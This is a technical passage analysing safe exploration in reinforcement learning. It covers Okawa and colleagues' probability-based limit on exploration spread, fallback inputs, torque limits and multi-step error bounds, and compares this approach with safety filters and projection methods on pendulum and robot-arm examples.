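This condition is the rule for the spread under a disturbance, with σ set to 0. The condition for back inputs has the same form but applies to the state τ steps ahead, so it includes the inputs, errors and disturbances of all τ steps. Okawa and colleagues point out that both conditions are linear in the inputs, so linear programming can find suitable inputs.

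For the pendulum, the stay torque instead comes from a formula, −ζ/0.15, which cancels the present speed ζ in one step. The torque is about −33 newton-metres at 5 radians per second and −40 at the limit of 6.

Keeping the speed within its limits takes much less torque than stopping the rod. With a quantile factor of 2.24, the upper speed limit requires u ≤ (4.54 − ζ)/0.15, and the lower limit requires u ≥ −(ζ + 5.54)/0.15. At 5 radians per second, any torque between −70 and −3.1 newton-metres satisfies both. At 6 radians per second, the weakest sufficient torque is −9.7 newton-metres. A controller that chose the sufficient torque closest to the policy's mean would interfere far less than one that stops the rod.

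The printed formula's term for the mean disturbance also appears to contain an error. It uses the mean for the angle, which is zero, where the mean for the speed, 0.5, seems intended. The error is harmless here because the next speed after a stay torque averages at most about 1.2 radians per second.

The arm needs less effort than the pendulum. Its formula gives about 6 volts at the first joint and 3.4 volts at the second when both joints turn at their limits.

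The designer can use the conditions to check whether a given input is safe, but they do not ensure that a safe input exists. Suppose a damper moves warm air between two server rooms, each with an upper temperature limit, so that any input cools one room and warms the other by the same amount. If both rooms are just below their limits and the servers are heating them, no damper position keeps both within limits. The linear programme then has no solution, even though the input affects both constrained temperatures, as the papers require. The theorem does not cover such a system, because its definition of the stay input assumes that a stay input exists at every safe state.

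When τ is greater than 1, the back condition restricts only the state at the end of the sequence, so the state may move further outside the constraints before then. A designer can prevent this by adding limits on the intermediate states to the linear programme.

### Motors with limited torque

The pendulum comes from Gym, a library of test problems for reinforcement learning. Gym's *Pendulum* gives a torque limit of 2 newton-metres in either direction, and the source code reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* reduces any larger requested torque to that limit. Okawa and colleagues took their network structure from Keras' example program *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG)*. That program reads the same limit from Gym and uses it to scale the inputs.

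Okawa and colleagues write the pendulum's equations without a torque limit and list none among their simulation parameters. Their method makes more sense without one, because the permitted spread at rest is 14.2 newton-metres and Gym's torque limit would clip nine draws in ten. However, they do not say that they removed Gym's limit.

If the torque limit was in force, the simulation did not meet the conditions of the theorem. A torque of two newton-metres changes the speed by 0.3 radians per second in one step, while gravity can add up to 0.735 and the steady push adds 0.5. If the rod is nearly horizontal and falling at 5 radians per second in the direction of the push, its next speed under full braking averages 5.94 and exceeds the speed limit about a quarter of the time. If it is falling at 5.5 radians per second, a violation is almost certain.

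With a torque limit of u_max newton-metres, a stay torque exists at every angle only for speeds up to 4.54 + 0.15u_max radians per second. This maximum speed is 4.84 radians per second when the torque limit is 2 newton-metres and 5.29 when it is 5. With a motor that can deliver 9.7 newton-metres, a stay torque exists at every angle and every permitted speed.

A weak motor also makes the one-step prediction inadequate. Suppose the rod starts upright and at rest, then tips over in the direction of the push. An energy calculation gives a speed of about 9 radians per second even if a 2 newton-metre motor brakes the rod all the way down. At the top, the margin is large, so the rule permits a wide spread, but a few steps later the violation may already be unavoidable.

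Limited actuators thus affect the fallback inputs much more than exploration, where cutting off extreme draws is usually harmless. If some safe states have no stay input, the designer has to find a smaller set in which every state has one, and use that set's limits in the rule for the spread. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the new limits would combine angle and speed, because a speed that is harmless at the bottom is dangerous just past the top.

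### Errors over several steps

Before using a back sequence, the designer must bound the combined effect of the model errors in all its steps. With two steps, the errors move the restricted quantity by

h_j·(A e₁ + e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the first and second step. The 2022 paper bounds this by the largest possible size of h_j·(A + I)e(x, u), which evaluates both errors at the same state and input. But the state changes between the two steps, so the errors can differ.

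For example, in a system with one state variable and A = −1, the paper's bound is zero however inaccurate the model is, because A + I is zero. The actual combined error is e₂ − e₁, which can reach 2δ if each error can lie anywhere between −δ and δ. A sequence that puts the predicted state exactly at the limit would then satisfy the condition, even though the actual state could end up 2δ outside the limit.

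The designer can easily correct the bound by taking the worst case of each term separately and adding the results, which gives δ + δ = 2δ in this example. The two-state example has a milder version of the same problem, because the entry of A for x₂ is −0.1. If x₂ had a limit, the paper's formula would give 0.36 for two steps, but the correct bound would be 0.44.

The mistake does not affect the 2022 simulations. The relevant entries of A are 1 for the pendulum's speed and 0.88 and 0.80 for the arm's joint speeds. When these entries are positive, the errors have the largest effect if they all have the same sign, and the paper's formula gives the correct bound.

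### From one step to every step

The rule for the spread and the stay input both ensure that a safe state is still safe one step later with probability at least p. But the chance constraint must hold at every step, including steps when the controller is still recovering from a violation. If p were equal to η, the time spent outside the constraints would bring the overall probability of being safe below η.

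In the 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues calculate the required p with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. For τ = 2, the chain has three states: inside the safe set, outside for the first step, and outside for the second. A system inside the safe set stays there with probability p. After one step outside, it returns with probability r, and after two steps outside, it returns for certain.

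Let s_k be the probability that the system is inside at step k. It can be inside at step k + 1 in three ways: it was inside at step k and stayed, it left after step k − 1 and spent one step outside, or it left after step k − 2 and spent two steps outside. Therefore

s_{k+1} = p s_k + (1 − p) r s_{k−1} + (1 − p)(1 − r) s_{k−2}

The three coefficients add up to 1, so each new probability is a weighted average of the previous three. The system starts inside, so the first probabilities are s₀ = 1, s₁ = p and s₂ ≥ p². All three are at least p², so every later average is too. The same argument for any τ gives a lower bound of p^τ at every step.

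To meet the chance constraint, the designer sets p^τ = η, so the one-step level p is η^(1/τ). For η = 0.95 and τ = 2, this gives the 0.975 used in the two-state example. If every return took two steps, no lower level would be enough. The probability of being inside the constraints would fall from 0.975 at the first step to exactly 0.95 at the second, and later settle near 0.952. With p = 0.95, it would fall to 0.90 at the second step.

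The coefficients add up to 1 only if p is the same at every step. In a real system, p is a minimum, and the actual probability varies with the state. A more direct argument avoids this difficulty. Consider any step n and look back τ steps:

- If the state was inside at step n − τ, it stays inside for the next τ steps with probability at least p^τ.
- If the state was outside at step n − τ, it re-enters by step n at the latest. Fewer than τ steps then remain, and it stays inside for all of them with a probability above p^τ.

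Either way, the state is within the constraints at step n with probability at least p^τ. The argument doesn't assume a Markov chain, but the one-step guarantee must hold whatever happened earlier. This rules out disturbances correlated over time, unless the controller accounts for the correlation.

### The cost of a slow return

A slower return requires a higher one-step level, but the effect on the spread is moderate. The table is for two constraints, with η = 0.95 and no disturbance.

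| Steps allowed for the return, τ | One-step level | Quantile factor | Spread, relative to τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 1.96 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.975 | 2.24 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 2.57 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 2.80 | 70% |

Iwane and colleagues patented this combination of a switch and a root (US patent 11619915). In the first claim, a computer derives the learner's one-step probability from the target probability and the number of steps a second, fixed controller needs to restore the constraint. That claim specifies the τ-th root, and another specifies the square root. The last independent claim, for a system of processors, omits the root and covers any setting based on the target probability and that number of steps.

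The method is intended for learning that continues after a violation without resetting the system. A wind turbine, unlike a simulation, cannot be returned to its starting state, and one claim covers wind power, with the power produced as the reward. According to the description, the constraints need not be linear for this part of the method. The switch works with any learner that can guarantee a one-step probability, so a designer could replace the Gaussian rule and keep the rest.

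In the simulations of both papers, however, τ = 2 is higher than necessary. Okawa and colleagues derive it from the number of steps needed to bring the whole state to a chosen point, but the controller only has to bring the constrained quantities back within their limits. Because the input affects those quantities in one step, a single input is often enough. In the two-state example, the input −0.3x₁ brings x₁ to within 0.4 of zero from any state. The pendulum's back sequence is a torque that cancels the speed, followed by zero torque, and the first torque alone returns the speed to the permitted range.

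With τ = 1, the permitted spread for the pendulum with its disturbance rises from 14.2 to 16.2 newton-metres at rest, and from 2.2 to 2.5 at 4 radians per second. Setting τ = 1 also avoids having to combine errors over several steps.

In the two-state simulation, the share of episodes within both limits met the requirement of 0.95, but at some steps it was below 0.987, the probability that the controller required for each limit separately. The share can be lower than 0.987 because that probability applies to a single limit after a safe state, while the share covers both limits and includes episodes that were already outside them.

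### A return that can fail

A normally distributed disturbance has no maximum, so no back sequence is certain to work. In the 2022 paper, Okawa and colleagues require a back sequence to return the state to within its constraints in at most τ steps with probability at least ξ. They set ξ = 0.9998 in both simulations, which allows up to one return in 5,000 to take longer.

In the Markov chain, the coefficients of the average then add up to at least p + (1 − p)ξ, which is more than ξ but may be less than 1. The lower bound can therefore shrink by a factor of ξ at each step, and the lemma in the paper gives ξᵏp^τ for step k. To compensate, the controller raises its one-step level over the episode:

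p_k = (η/ξᵏ)^(1/τ)

For the pendulum, the level rises from 0.975 to 0.984 over 100 steps, which raises the quantile factor from 2.24 to 2.42. This increase alone lowers the permitted spread at rest from 14.2 to 13.1 newton-metres by the end of an episode.

This correction also limits the length of an episode. With ξ = 0.9998, the required level reaches 1 after about 256 steps, or 13 seconds for the pendulum, and no exploration is possible after that. Okawa and colleagues exclude this case by requiring ξ to exceed η^(1/T) for an episode of T steps. A machine that runs without resets would need ξ to be extremely close to 1.

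The published proof has a gap here. The lemma assumes that the one-step probability has a single minimum p throughout the episode, but the controller's level changes with time. The only minimum that applies to every step is the first level, η^(1/τ). With this value, the lemma guarantees only ξᵏη, which at step 100 is 0.931 instead of 0.95.

Fixing the level at its final value closes the gap. If the controller uses p = (η/ξ^T)^(1/τ) from the start, the lemma applies as stated and gives a lower bound of ηξ^(k−T) at step k. Since k is at most T and ξ is below 1, this bound is never less than η. The pendulum's quantile factor would be 2.42 throughout, and its spread would be about 8 per cent smaller at the first step and practically unchanged at the last.

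The controller doesn't have to give up even that much, because the theorem's conclusion is true for the changing level. To see why, first suppose that every late return arrives on time. If we look back τ steps as before, the probability of being inside at step n is at least the product of the last τ one-step levels. For the pendulum, this lower bound is about 0.969 at step 100.

The real system can differ from the imagined one only if a late return has occurred. For that to happen, the state must leave the safe set, which has a probability of at most 0.0253 at each step, and the return must then fail, which has a probability of at most 0.0002. Such a failure could matter at 98 steps, so the total probability is at most 0.0005. The state is therefore in the safe set at step 100 with a probability of at least 0.968, above the required 0.95. The same comparison works at every earlier step and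 for other values of τ and ξ that the paper allows.

This calculation also shows that the level does not need to rise. The factor ξᵏ allows for a failed return at every step, but a return can fail only after the state has left the safe set, which rarely happens. A constant one-step level of 0.9750, instead of 0.9747, is enough for 100 steps of the pendulum and keeps the quantile factor at 2.24.

The pendulum's actual probability of returning is much closer to 1 than 0.9998 is. After a torque that cancels the speed, the average next speed is more than 47 standard deviations of the disturbance from the nearest limit. With an unlimited motor and an accurate error bound, the designer could use τ = 1 and in practice treat the return as certain.

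### A whole episode without a violation

If the designer knew only that the limits hold with probability 0.95 at each step, the guaranteed probability of 15 steps without a violation would be 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 0.25. The one-step level is more useful because it applies after every safe state, whatever happened before. In the two-state example, the system starts within the limits and stays there for 15 steps with probability at least 0.975¹⁵, or about 0.68.

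Okawa and colleagues mention as a practical advantage of their guarantee that it allows this kind of calculation of the probability of meeting the constraints over successive steps, but they do not give a number for their own simulations. For 100 steps of the pendulum, the product of the rising one-step levels is only 0.13. The actual probability is probably higher, because gravity rarely has the worst effect that the rule allows for, but neither paper reports how many episodes had no violations.

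A designer who needs a guarantee for the whole episode can use the same rule with a smaller risk at each step. The earlier calculation for 100 steps and two constraints gave a quantile factor of 3.48, which reduces the spread by about a third compared with the factors of 2.24 to 2.42 in the 2022 simulation. The table shows the same calculation for the pendulum with its disturbance and a mean torque of zero, and its last row covers a full training run of 100 episodes.

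| What must hold with probability 0.95 | Quantile factor | σ at rest | σ at 4 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits at each step, with τ = 2 | 2.24 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Both limits throughout an episode of 100 steps | 3.48 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Both limits throughout all 10,000 steps of a run | 4.56 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one episode to a hundred reduces the spread by about a quarter at rest and a third at 4 radians per second. In the two-state example, where an episode has only 15 steps, the factor for a whole episode is 2.94, and the spread at the starting state falls from 3.62 to 2.76.

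This guarantee does not depend on the back inputs, because the controller uses them only after a violation has occurred. Neither τ nor ξ appears in the calculation. The stay input matters more, because it must now meet the stricter level too. At 6 radians per second, the weakest sufficient torque rises from 9.7 to 10.6 newton-metres.

The controller can recover a little of the lost spread by tracking how much of the allowed risk it has used. A stay torque that stops the rod has almost no chance of causing a violation, so the controller can use that step's share of the risk later. The guarantee still holds if the controller sets each step's share before drawing the input and the shares never add up to more than 0.05. If the controller knew in advance that half the steps of an episode would need a stay torque, it could double the risk allowed at each of the others. This would lower the factor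 from 3.48 to 3.29 and widen the spread by at least 6 per cent.

A low risk at each step also makes the guarantee depend more on the assumed distribution of the disturbance. The 100-step guarantee allows each constraint a risk of 0.00025 per step, and few designers can justify a normal model of wind at probabilities that small. If they know only the mean and variance, the distribution-free factor is 63 instead of 3.48. For the pendulum, the disturbance alone would then need a margin of 6.3 radians per second, more than the 4.8 available at rest. No exploration around zero torque would be possible at any speed in the direction of the push.

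## What a limited spread does to learning

Every safeguard described so far either narrows the range of inputs the controller tries or replaces the policy's input with another, and both change the data the policy learns from. For the adjusted spread, the main evidence on learning speed is Okawa and colleagues' 2020 simulation of a system with two state variables. The system learned slowly with σ fixed at 1 and broke its limits too often with σ fixed at 10. With the adjusted σ, it avoided both problems.

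### How the learner worked

The policy's mean μ(x) and the critic's estimate V(x) are both weighted sums of 121 bell-shaped functions of the state. V(x) estimates the future cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better. After each step, the program compares the outcome with that estimate:

D = −cost + V(next state) − V(state)

It then changes each weight w of the mean by

β × D × (u − μ)/σ² × ∂μ/∂w

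where β is the learning rate. Every 50 episodes, Okawa and colleagues recorded the cumulative cost of the policy with exploration switched off.

The published settings suggest that the critic hardly learned. Its learning rate was 10⁻¹⁰ and none of the 121 functions exceeds 1, so over all 225,000 steps it could close less than 0.3 per cent of the gap between its estimate and the true costs. Unless the critic started near the right values, the policy in effect minimized only the cost of the next step. That is good enough in this system, because the state returns towards the origin by itself. Applying no input from (5, 5) gives a total cost of about 480,000 over an episode, while the published cost curves are plotted on a scale of up to 8 million, so the policy probably started out much worse than doing nothing. The simulation gives little information about tasks in which the benefit of an input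 comes many steps later, such as swinging up a pendulum.

### What the penalties did

The fixed-spread runs ended an episode at the first violation and applied a penalty of up to 15 times the cost of a step. The adjusted-spread run had no penalty and continued the episode with back inputs.

Ending the episodes made σ = 10 look safer than it was. From any state near the origin, a draw with this spread has about a one in three chance of taking x₁ past a limit. The share of episodes within the limits should therefore be far below 0.95 at every step, but Okawa and colleagues report that it was too low only at some steps. This is probably because an episode that had ended could not violate the limits again, and after six steps only about a tenth of the episodes would still be running.

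The penalty also made the run with σ = 10 learn faster. It multiplied the cost of large inputs in both directions, which pushed the mean towards the middle. By the update formula above, it made the average correction at the first step more than ten times as strong. Without the penalty, the run might have learned much more slowly.

The penalty doesn't explain why the adjusted spread learned faster than σ = 1, because neither of those runs had penalties to speak of. The usual explanation is that a small spread gives the learner a weak signal. In this simulation, the formula does not support it. The cost of a step is 100,000 times the squared distance of the next state from the origin, plus u². It is therefore exactly quadratic in the input and has the form a(u − u\*)² plus a constant, where u\* is the best input for that state and a is about 200,000. Writing u = μ + v and averaging over the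 normal variable v gives

average of −cost × v/σ² = −2a(μ − u\*)

On average, the mean moves towards u\* at the same rate for any σ. A wider spread produces larger differences in cost, but the formula divides by σ², which cancels the effect.

Coverage may account for part of the difference. With σ = 1, successive episodes pass through nearly the same states, so the policy learns little about the states it will reach once its mean has changed. The program may also have scaled its updates differently from the printed formula. Okawa and colleagues do not report enough detail to decide between these explanations.

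### When a small spread makes learning noisy

The average correction may not depend on σ, but its random error does. Suppose the critic predicts the average cost correctly, and let s be the standard deviation of everything in D that has nothing to do with the input, such as the effect of wind. From the moments of the normal distribution, the variance of a single correction is

8a²(μ − u\*)² + 10a²σ² + s²/σ²

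The middle term grows with the spread, because wide exploration causes large swings in cost. The last term grows as the spread shrinks, because the formula divides an outside disturbance by a small number. A small spread therefore causes a lot of noise only when s is large enough for the last term to dominate. The noise is smallest when σ² = s/(a√10).

The 2020 system has no disturbance, but its critic was probably inaccurate. A constant error in D is also divided by σ, so a smaller σ may have made the updates more or less noisy, depending on the size of that error. The pendulum in the 2022 paper has a disturbance. When the pendulum is at rest, exploration with the permitted σ of 14.2 newton-metres changes the next speed by about 2.1 radians per second, and the disturbance changes it by 0.1. At 4.5 radians per second, the permitted σ is only 0.4 newton-metres, and exploration changes the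 speed by 0.06, less than the disturbance does. If the cost has the same slope and outside noise in both situations, the number of samples needed to measure that slope grows with 1/σ², so the learner would need over a thousand times as many samples at 4.5 radians per second as at rest.

Near a limit, the controller also tries only inputs close to its current mean. If much stronger braking would be better, it can find this only by moving the mean there in small steps. This difficulty shrinks if the best input lies away from the limit, because each step toward it increases the margin and the spread. But if the best input lies close to the limit, exploration stays narrow where accuracy matters most.

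### A spread that depends on the mean

The permitted spread σ depends on the policy's mean, so changing the weights also changes σ. The formula above omits this effect because Okawa and colleagues treat the covariance as independent of the weights. This looks like an error, since the full gradient of the expected cost has another term for the change in σ.

Leaving the term out is better. Exploration adds to the cost, and with the term included, the learner could reduce that addition by moving its mean towards a limit, where the rule permits less exploration. At (5, 5), the input that minimizes the cost of the next step is −0.62. With the complete gradient, the mean would settle at 0.83 instead, because σ is 3.25 there rather than 3.90. This would lower the cost during training but result in a worse policy afterwards.

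### Learning from fallback inputs

The update formula assumes that the policy drew the input, but the policy does not draw the stay and back inputs. The 2020 algorithm as printed still updates the policy after every step.

Suppose the state is (5, 5) and the mean is 9, so that no spread is safe and the controller applies zero. Then u − μ is −9. If the critic has learned nothing, D is minus the cost, which is always negative. The product of D and u − μ is therefore positive, and the update raises the mean further past the limit. With Gaussian draws, such changes cancel on average because inputs fall below the mean as often as above it, but a stay input of zero is always on the same side of the mean. The formula also divides by σ², which is undefined at such a step.

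An accurate critic removes the push, because it predicts the result of a zero input and D averages to zero. The mean then stays where it is. The simplest repair is to update only the critic after a fallback input. The learner still gets no direct information about how to bring the mean back, so it has to rely on what it learns in neighbouring states, where exploration is still possible.

DDPG, the algorithm in the 2022 simulations of Okawa and colleagues, can make better use of these steps. The training target for its cost estimate Q(x, u) is

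cost + γ Q(next state, μ(next state))

where γ is the discount factor. This target is valid for any input, whoever chose it, so a stay torque is as good a data point as a Gaussian draw. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy.

The target is still computed as if the controller will apply the policy's mean at the next state, even if that mean is unsafe and the controller would replace it. The designer can correct this by using the stay input in the target at such states. The data may also have a gap between the stay torques and the policy's own draws. At 5 radians per second, the stay torque in the 2022 paper is about −33 newton-metres, while the draws may lie within a few newton-metres of zero, so the network has to estimate the cost of the torques in between without data. Applying the weakest sufficient torque instead, about −3 newton-metres, would give data much closer to the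 policy's draws.

DDPG updates the mean using the slope of Q with respect to the action, and σ doesn't appear in that calculation. A narrow spread still makes the slope harder to estimate, because the Q network can learn it only from actions that differ.

### Correcting the input after drawing it

Most other methods do not adjust the spread. They let the policy propose any input, then replace any unsafe input with the nearest safe one. This mechanism is called a safety filter, and the replacement is called a projection.

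*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear model of each constrained quantity. The next value is approximately the current value plus g(x)·u, where u is the input and a small neural network computes the vector g(x) from the state x. If the proposed input would break a limit, the filter subtracts from it the smallest multiple of g(x) that prevents this. The formula takes three lines of code, but it assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time.

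The method has no error bound. The network learns from 1,000 episodes of random inputs before the main training, and these episodes end when the system breaks a limit. Users therefore have to accept violations at this stage or, as Dalal and colleagues suggest, collect the data with stricter limits and a backup controller. They tested the filter with DDPG on a simulated ball and a simulated spaceship, two tasks each, and kept a small distance from the walls to allow for inertia. In ten runs of each task, they counted no violations in the evaluation episodes that followed the training episodes. Without the filter, DDPG never learned the spaceship tasks, even with a penalty for approaching the walls. Learning was faster with the filter partly because each collision ended the episode before the ship reached its target.

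*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a filter based on a control barrier function. For a linear limit, this function can be the distance to the limit, and the filter lets the system use up at most a fixed fraction of that distance in one step. If x₁ is 5, its limit is 10 and the fraction is one half, the next x₁ may be at most 7.5. The filter uses a quadratic program to find the smallest correction that meets this condition. It needs a nominal model, exact knowledge of how the input acts on the system, and a confidence interval for the rest of the dynamics, which it learns during operation. If the actuators are too weak to meet the condition, the filter permits the smallest possible breach.

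A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and accepts an input only if it can find later inputs that keep the system safe despite model error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) distinguishes such inputs from those that merely meet the limits now. The distinction matters for the pendulum with a weak motor, where a one-step rule detects the danger too late. However, the designer needs error bounds that hold over several steps, and the controller must solve a planning problem at each step.

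### The same draw under both designs

In the two-state example at (5, 5), with a model error of up to 0.4, inputs between −11.1 and 8.1 are certain to keep x₁ within its limits. The table compares the spread rule with drawing inputs with σ = 4 and using a filter to move any draw outside this interval to the nearer end. The third column gives the average correction to the mean, relative to a learner with the same σ and no filter, for the cost of the next step.

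| Mean μ | Draws moved to an end of the interval | Average correction that remains | σ under the spread rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 70% | 3.62 |
| 4 | 15% | 64% | 1.83 |
| 8 | 49% | 32% | 0.04 |
| 12 | 84% | 9% | none |

When the policy's mean is 8, the filter applies exactly 8.1 about half the time and smaller inputs the rest of the time. The applied inputs average 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Under the spread rule, the applied inputs remain normally distributed around 8, but practically all of them lie between 7.9 and 8.1.

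If the error bound is correct, the filter is better on safety and coverage. It never breaks a limit, whereas the spread rule leaves a small risk of doing so, and it still allows widely varied inputs close to the limit. It can also handle a random disturbance if both ends of the interval are moved inwards by the quantile factor times the disturbance's standard deviation. Neither Fujitsu paper tests the method against a filter. Okawa and colleagues compare it with the methods of Dalal and of Cheng only in terms of the knowledge each method requires.

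When the error bound is too small, which method breaks the limit more often depends on the mean. Suppose the true error in x₁ is 0.8 towards the upper limit instead of 0.4. With a mean of 4, the filter breaks the limit in 18 per cent of draws, because every draw that it moved to 8.1 is now unsafe, while the spread rule breaks it in 2 per cent. With a mean of 8, the filter breaks it in about half of draws and the spread rule in nearly all of them.

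### What a filter does to the gradient

The filter weakens the average correction because it maps many different draws to the same applied input. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Whether the policy proposes 9 or 20, the system receives 8.1 and the cost is the same, so the learner gets no signal that 9 is closer to a good input.

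A Gaussian policy can still learn correctly behind a filter if the formula uses the input that the policy drew rather than the one that the filter applied. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient is then unbiased, although the applied inputs no longer have an ordinary density. If the program uses the applied input, u − μ is negative at every step when the mean is 12, and the correction has the same kind of bias as with a stay input.

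A learner with a deterministic policy, such as DDPG, can treat the filter as part of the system. The critic then learns that the cost is flat beyond the limit, so the policy has no slope to follow there. The learner can instead treat the filter as part of the policy and differentiate through it. For linear limits, Gros and colleagues show that this removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the active limit. With one input, that is the whole gradient, but with the robot arm's two voltages, the learner can still improve the second voltage while the first is at its limit. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that losing the gradient can leave the optimization stuck indefinitely.

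Markgraf and colleagues compared both treatments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the system worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs did not converge when the filter was part of the policy. They attribute the difference to the critic being inexact, which leaves some slope to follow beyond the limit. With a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of a state, the two treatments gave identical results, as their theory predicts.

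The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and applied inputs. In the table's last row, a penalty with the same weight a as the cost would raise the average correction from 9 to 42 per cent. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties improved the stochastic learner greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly on energy management. Penalties made it slightly worse on the navigation task, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the penalty discourages inputs that would follow it. They also cite quadrotor hardware experiments, published in 2025, that support proportional penalties.

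The spread rule keeps the full average correction as long as any exploration is possible, but loses it completely once the controller applies a stay input. The same remedy would help here. A penalty on the distance between the policy's mean and the nearest mean with a sufficient margin would push the policy's mean back toward that margin, but neither Fujitsu paper includes one.

Gros and colleagues also object that the safe input nearest to the best unrestricted input may not be the best safe input, a problem that affects stay inputs too. Suppose two heaters have the cost (u₁ + u₂ − 4)² + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)², and u₁ must not exceed 1. Without the limit, the best choice is 2 for both. The nearest permitted choice is (1, 2), with a cost of 1.1, but (1, 2.8) has a cost of only 0.36 because the second heater makes up for the first. For methods that learn Q, Gros and colleagues recommend minimizing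 Q directly over the safe inputs. A designer could choose the stay input in the same way, once the estimate of Q is good enough.

The designer can also avoid the pile-up at the limit by drawing again whenever a draw falls outside the safe interval. The actions then follow a normal distribution with its ends cut off, which has an ordinary density. If only the upper end L of the interval matters, the learner must add φ(k)/(σΦ(k)) to (u − μ)/σ² in the update, where k = (L − μ)/σ. Redrawing keeps most of the filter's coverage, but the controller needs many attempts if the mean is far outside the interval.

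### Filters that learn

Two papers replace the exact projection with a learned one. *FAITH* (2026) addresses systems with so many inputs that solving the projection at every step takes too long. It trains a network to output the correction directly, using a loss that penalizes the size of the correction and any inputs that a learned critic rates as unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the filter as a second reinforcement learner. The filter receives a reward for every step inside the safe set, a large penalty for leaving it, and a penalty for large corrections so that it interferes as little as possible.

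These filters require less prior knowledge but offer weaker assurance. The guarantee in *FAITH* holds only up to the errors of the trained networks, and nobody can state those errors in advance as the spread rule requires.

| Design | What it needs | What happens to the gradient near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted spread | Linear model, error bound, fallback inputs | Full average correction, then none once exploration stops |
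| Linear safety layer | Recorded steps, including some near the limits | Fades as the mean moves past the limit |
| Control barrier function | Nominal model, exact effect of the input, confidence interval for the rest | Fades in the same way |
| Predictive filter | Model, error bounds over several steps, a way to plan | Fades in the same way, but from an earlier point |
| Learned filter | Training data with examples of unsafe inputs | Depends on what the filter has learned |

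### Reducing the spread as learning progresses

The spread rule calculates how much exploration is safe, which may be far more than the learner needs. In the 2020 simulation, σ was still about 4 in the final episode. By the cost formula, exploration with that spread adds about 3 million to the cost of each step, or about 45 million per episode. Without exploration, the total cost of the episode would be less than half a million. Okawa and colleagues measured the published cost curves with exploration switched off, so the curves omit this added cost, which a real machine would incur while exploring.

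Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear–Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a policy gradient to adjust both the mean and the covariance of a Gaussian policy from data. Their problem has linear dynamics, a quadratic reward and no limits on the state, and the random fluctuations grow or shrink with the input. An entropy bonus keeps the variance from collapsing early, and the weight of this bonus falls towards zero during training.

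They object to spreads that are fixed or follow a schedule, because these need extensive tuning and ignore what the learner has found out so far. A schedule that only decreases keeps reducing exploration even when there is already too little. Their algorithm, which learns the variance, has regret of order N^(3/4), where regret is the total shortfall against the best policy over N episodes. Earlier work proved the same order for a fixed schedule, so the theoretical result does not show an advantage. In their numerical experiments, learning the variance did give lower regret.

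The controller can combine the two ideas by computing one spread from the learner's progress and another from the margin, then using the smaller. The one-step guarantee still holds, because reducing σ below the permitted value only lowers the risk. If the learner's own σ had fallen to 0.5 by the end of the 2020 simulation, exploration would have added about 50,000 to the cost of each step instead of 3 million. With a disturbance, the learner should not reduce σ too far while the policy is still changing, because a small σ makes the term s²/σ² large and the learner's corrections unreliable.

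## Estimating the model error while exploring

Okawa and colleagues fix the error bounds before learning starts. A run of their pendulum simulation records 10,000 steps, yet the controller makes the same allowance for gravity at the last step as at the first. It could instead use the recorded data to estimate the model error. Subtracting the linear prediction Ax + Bu from the measured state after each step leaves the model error plus the disturbance, and the disturbance largely averages out over many steps. The controller could then replace the fixed bound with one that shrinks.

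### How the spread sets the speed of identification

Take a system with one state variable and one input:

next x = ax + bu + w

Suppose the controller knows a, wants to estimate the input gain b, and draws u with mean zero and spread σ. Let y be the next state minus ax, so that y = bu + w. Least squares estimates b as Σu_i y_i / Σu_i², and the error of this estimate is Σu_i w_i / Σu_i². If the disturbances are independent with standard deviation σ_w, the error has standard deviation σ_w/√(Σu_i²). After N steps, the sum of the squared inputs is about Nσ², so

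standard error of b ≈ σ_w / (σ√N)

With σ_w = 0.1, σ = 1 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.01, and a 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±0.02. With σ = 0.1, the controller needs 10,000 steps for the same accuracy.

The formula also holds if a is unknown and the policy's mean is proportional to the state, so that u = Kx + v. The next state is then (a + bK)x + bv + w. Without the random part v, the controller can estimate only the sum a + bK, however many steps it records.

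A small spread therefore slows the learning that would permit a larger one. Suppose the true gain is 1, the designer knows it to within ±1, the mean input is zero, the disturbance has standard deviation 0.1 and the quantile factor is 2.24. With a margin of 3, the rule that allows for both gain error and the disturbance permits σ = 0.67. After 100 steps at that spread, the interval for the gain is ±0.03 and the permitted σ almost doubles, to 1.30. With a margin of 0.3, the total standard deviation may be at most 0.3/2.24 = 0.134. Because variances add, the disturbance leaves √(0.134² − 0.1²) = 0.089 for exploration. The gain could be as large as 2, so the permitted σ is 0.045 at first. After 100 steps the interval is still ±0.44, and the permitted σ rises only to 0.062.

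In a linear system this is a minor problem, because the gain is the same everywhere and the controller can measure it far from the limits. Estimating the pendulum's gain with a standard error of 1 per cent takes about 22 steps of exploration at rest, but would take well over 20,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, at 4.5 radians per second. If the motor delivered less torque at high speed, the measurements at rest would not give the gain near the limit, and the controller would have to estimate it there at the slower rate.

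The formula also shows that a learner estimates the model less accurately if it reduces its exploration too quickly. If the spread at step k is 1/√k, the standard error after 10,000 steps is 0.032, compared with 0.001 for a constant spread of 1. If the spread is 1/k, the sum of the squared inputs stays below about 1.6, so the standard error never falls below 0.078.

### What a smaller bound is worth

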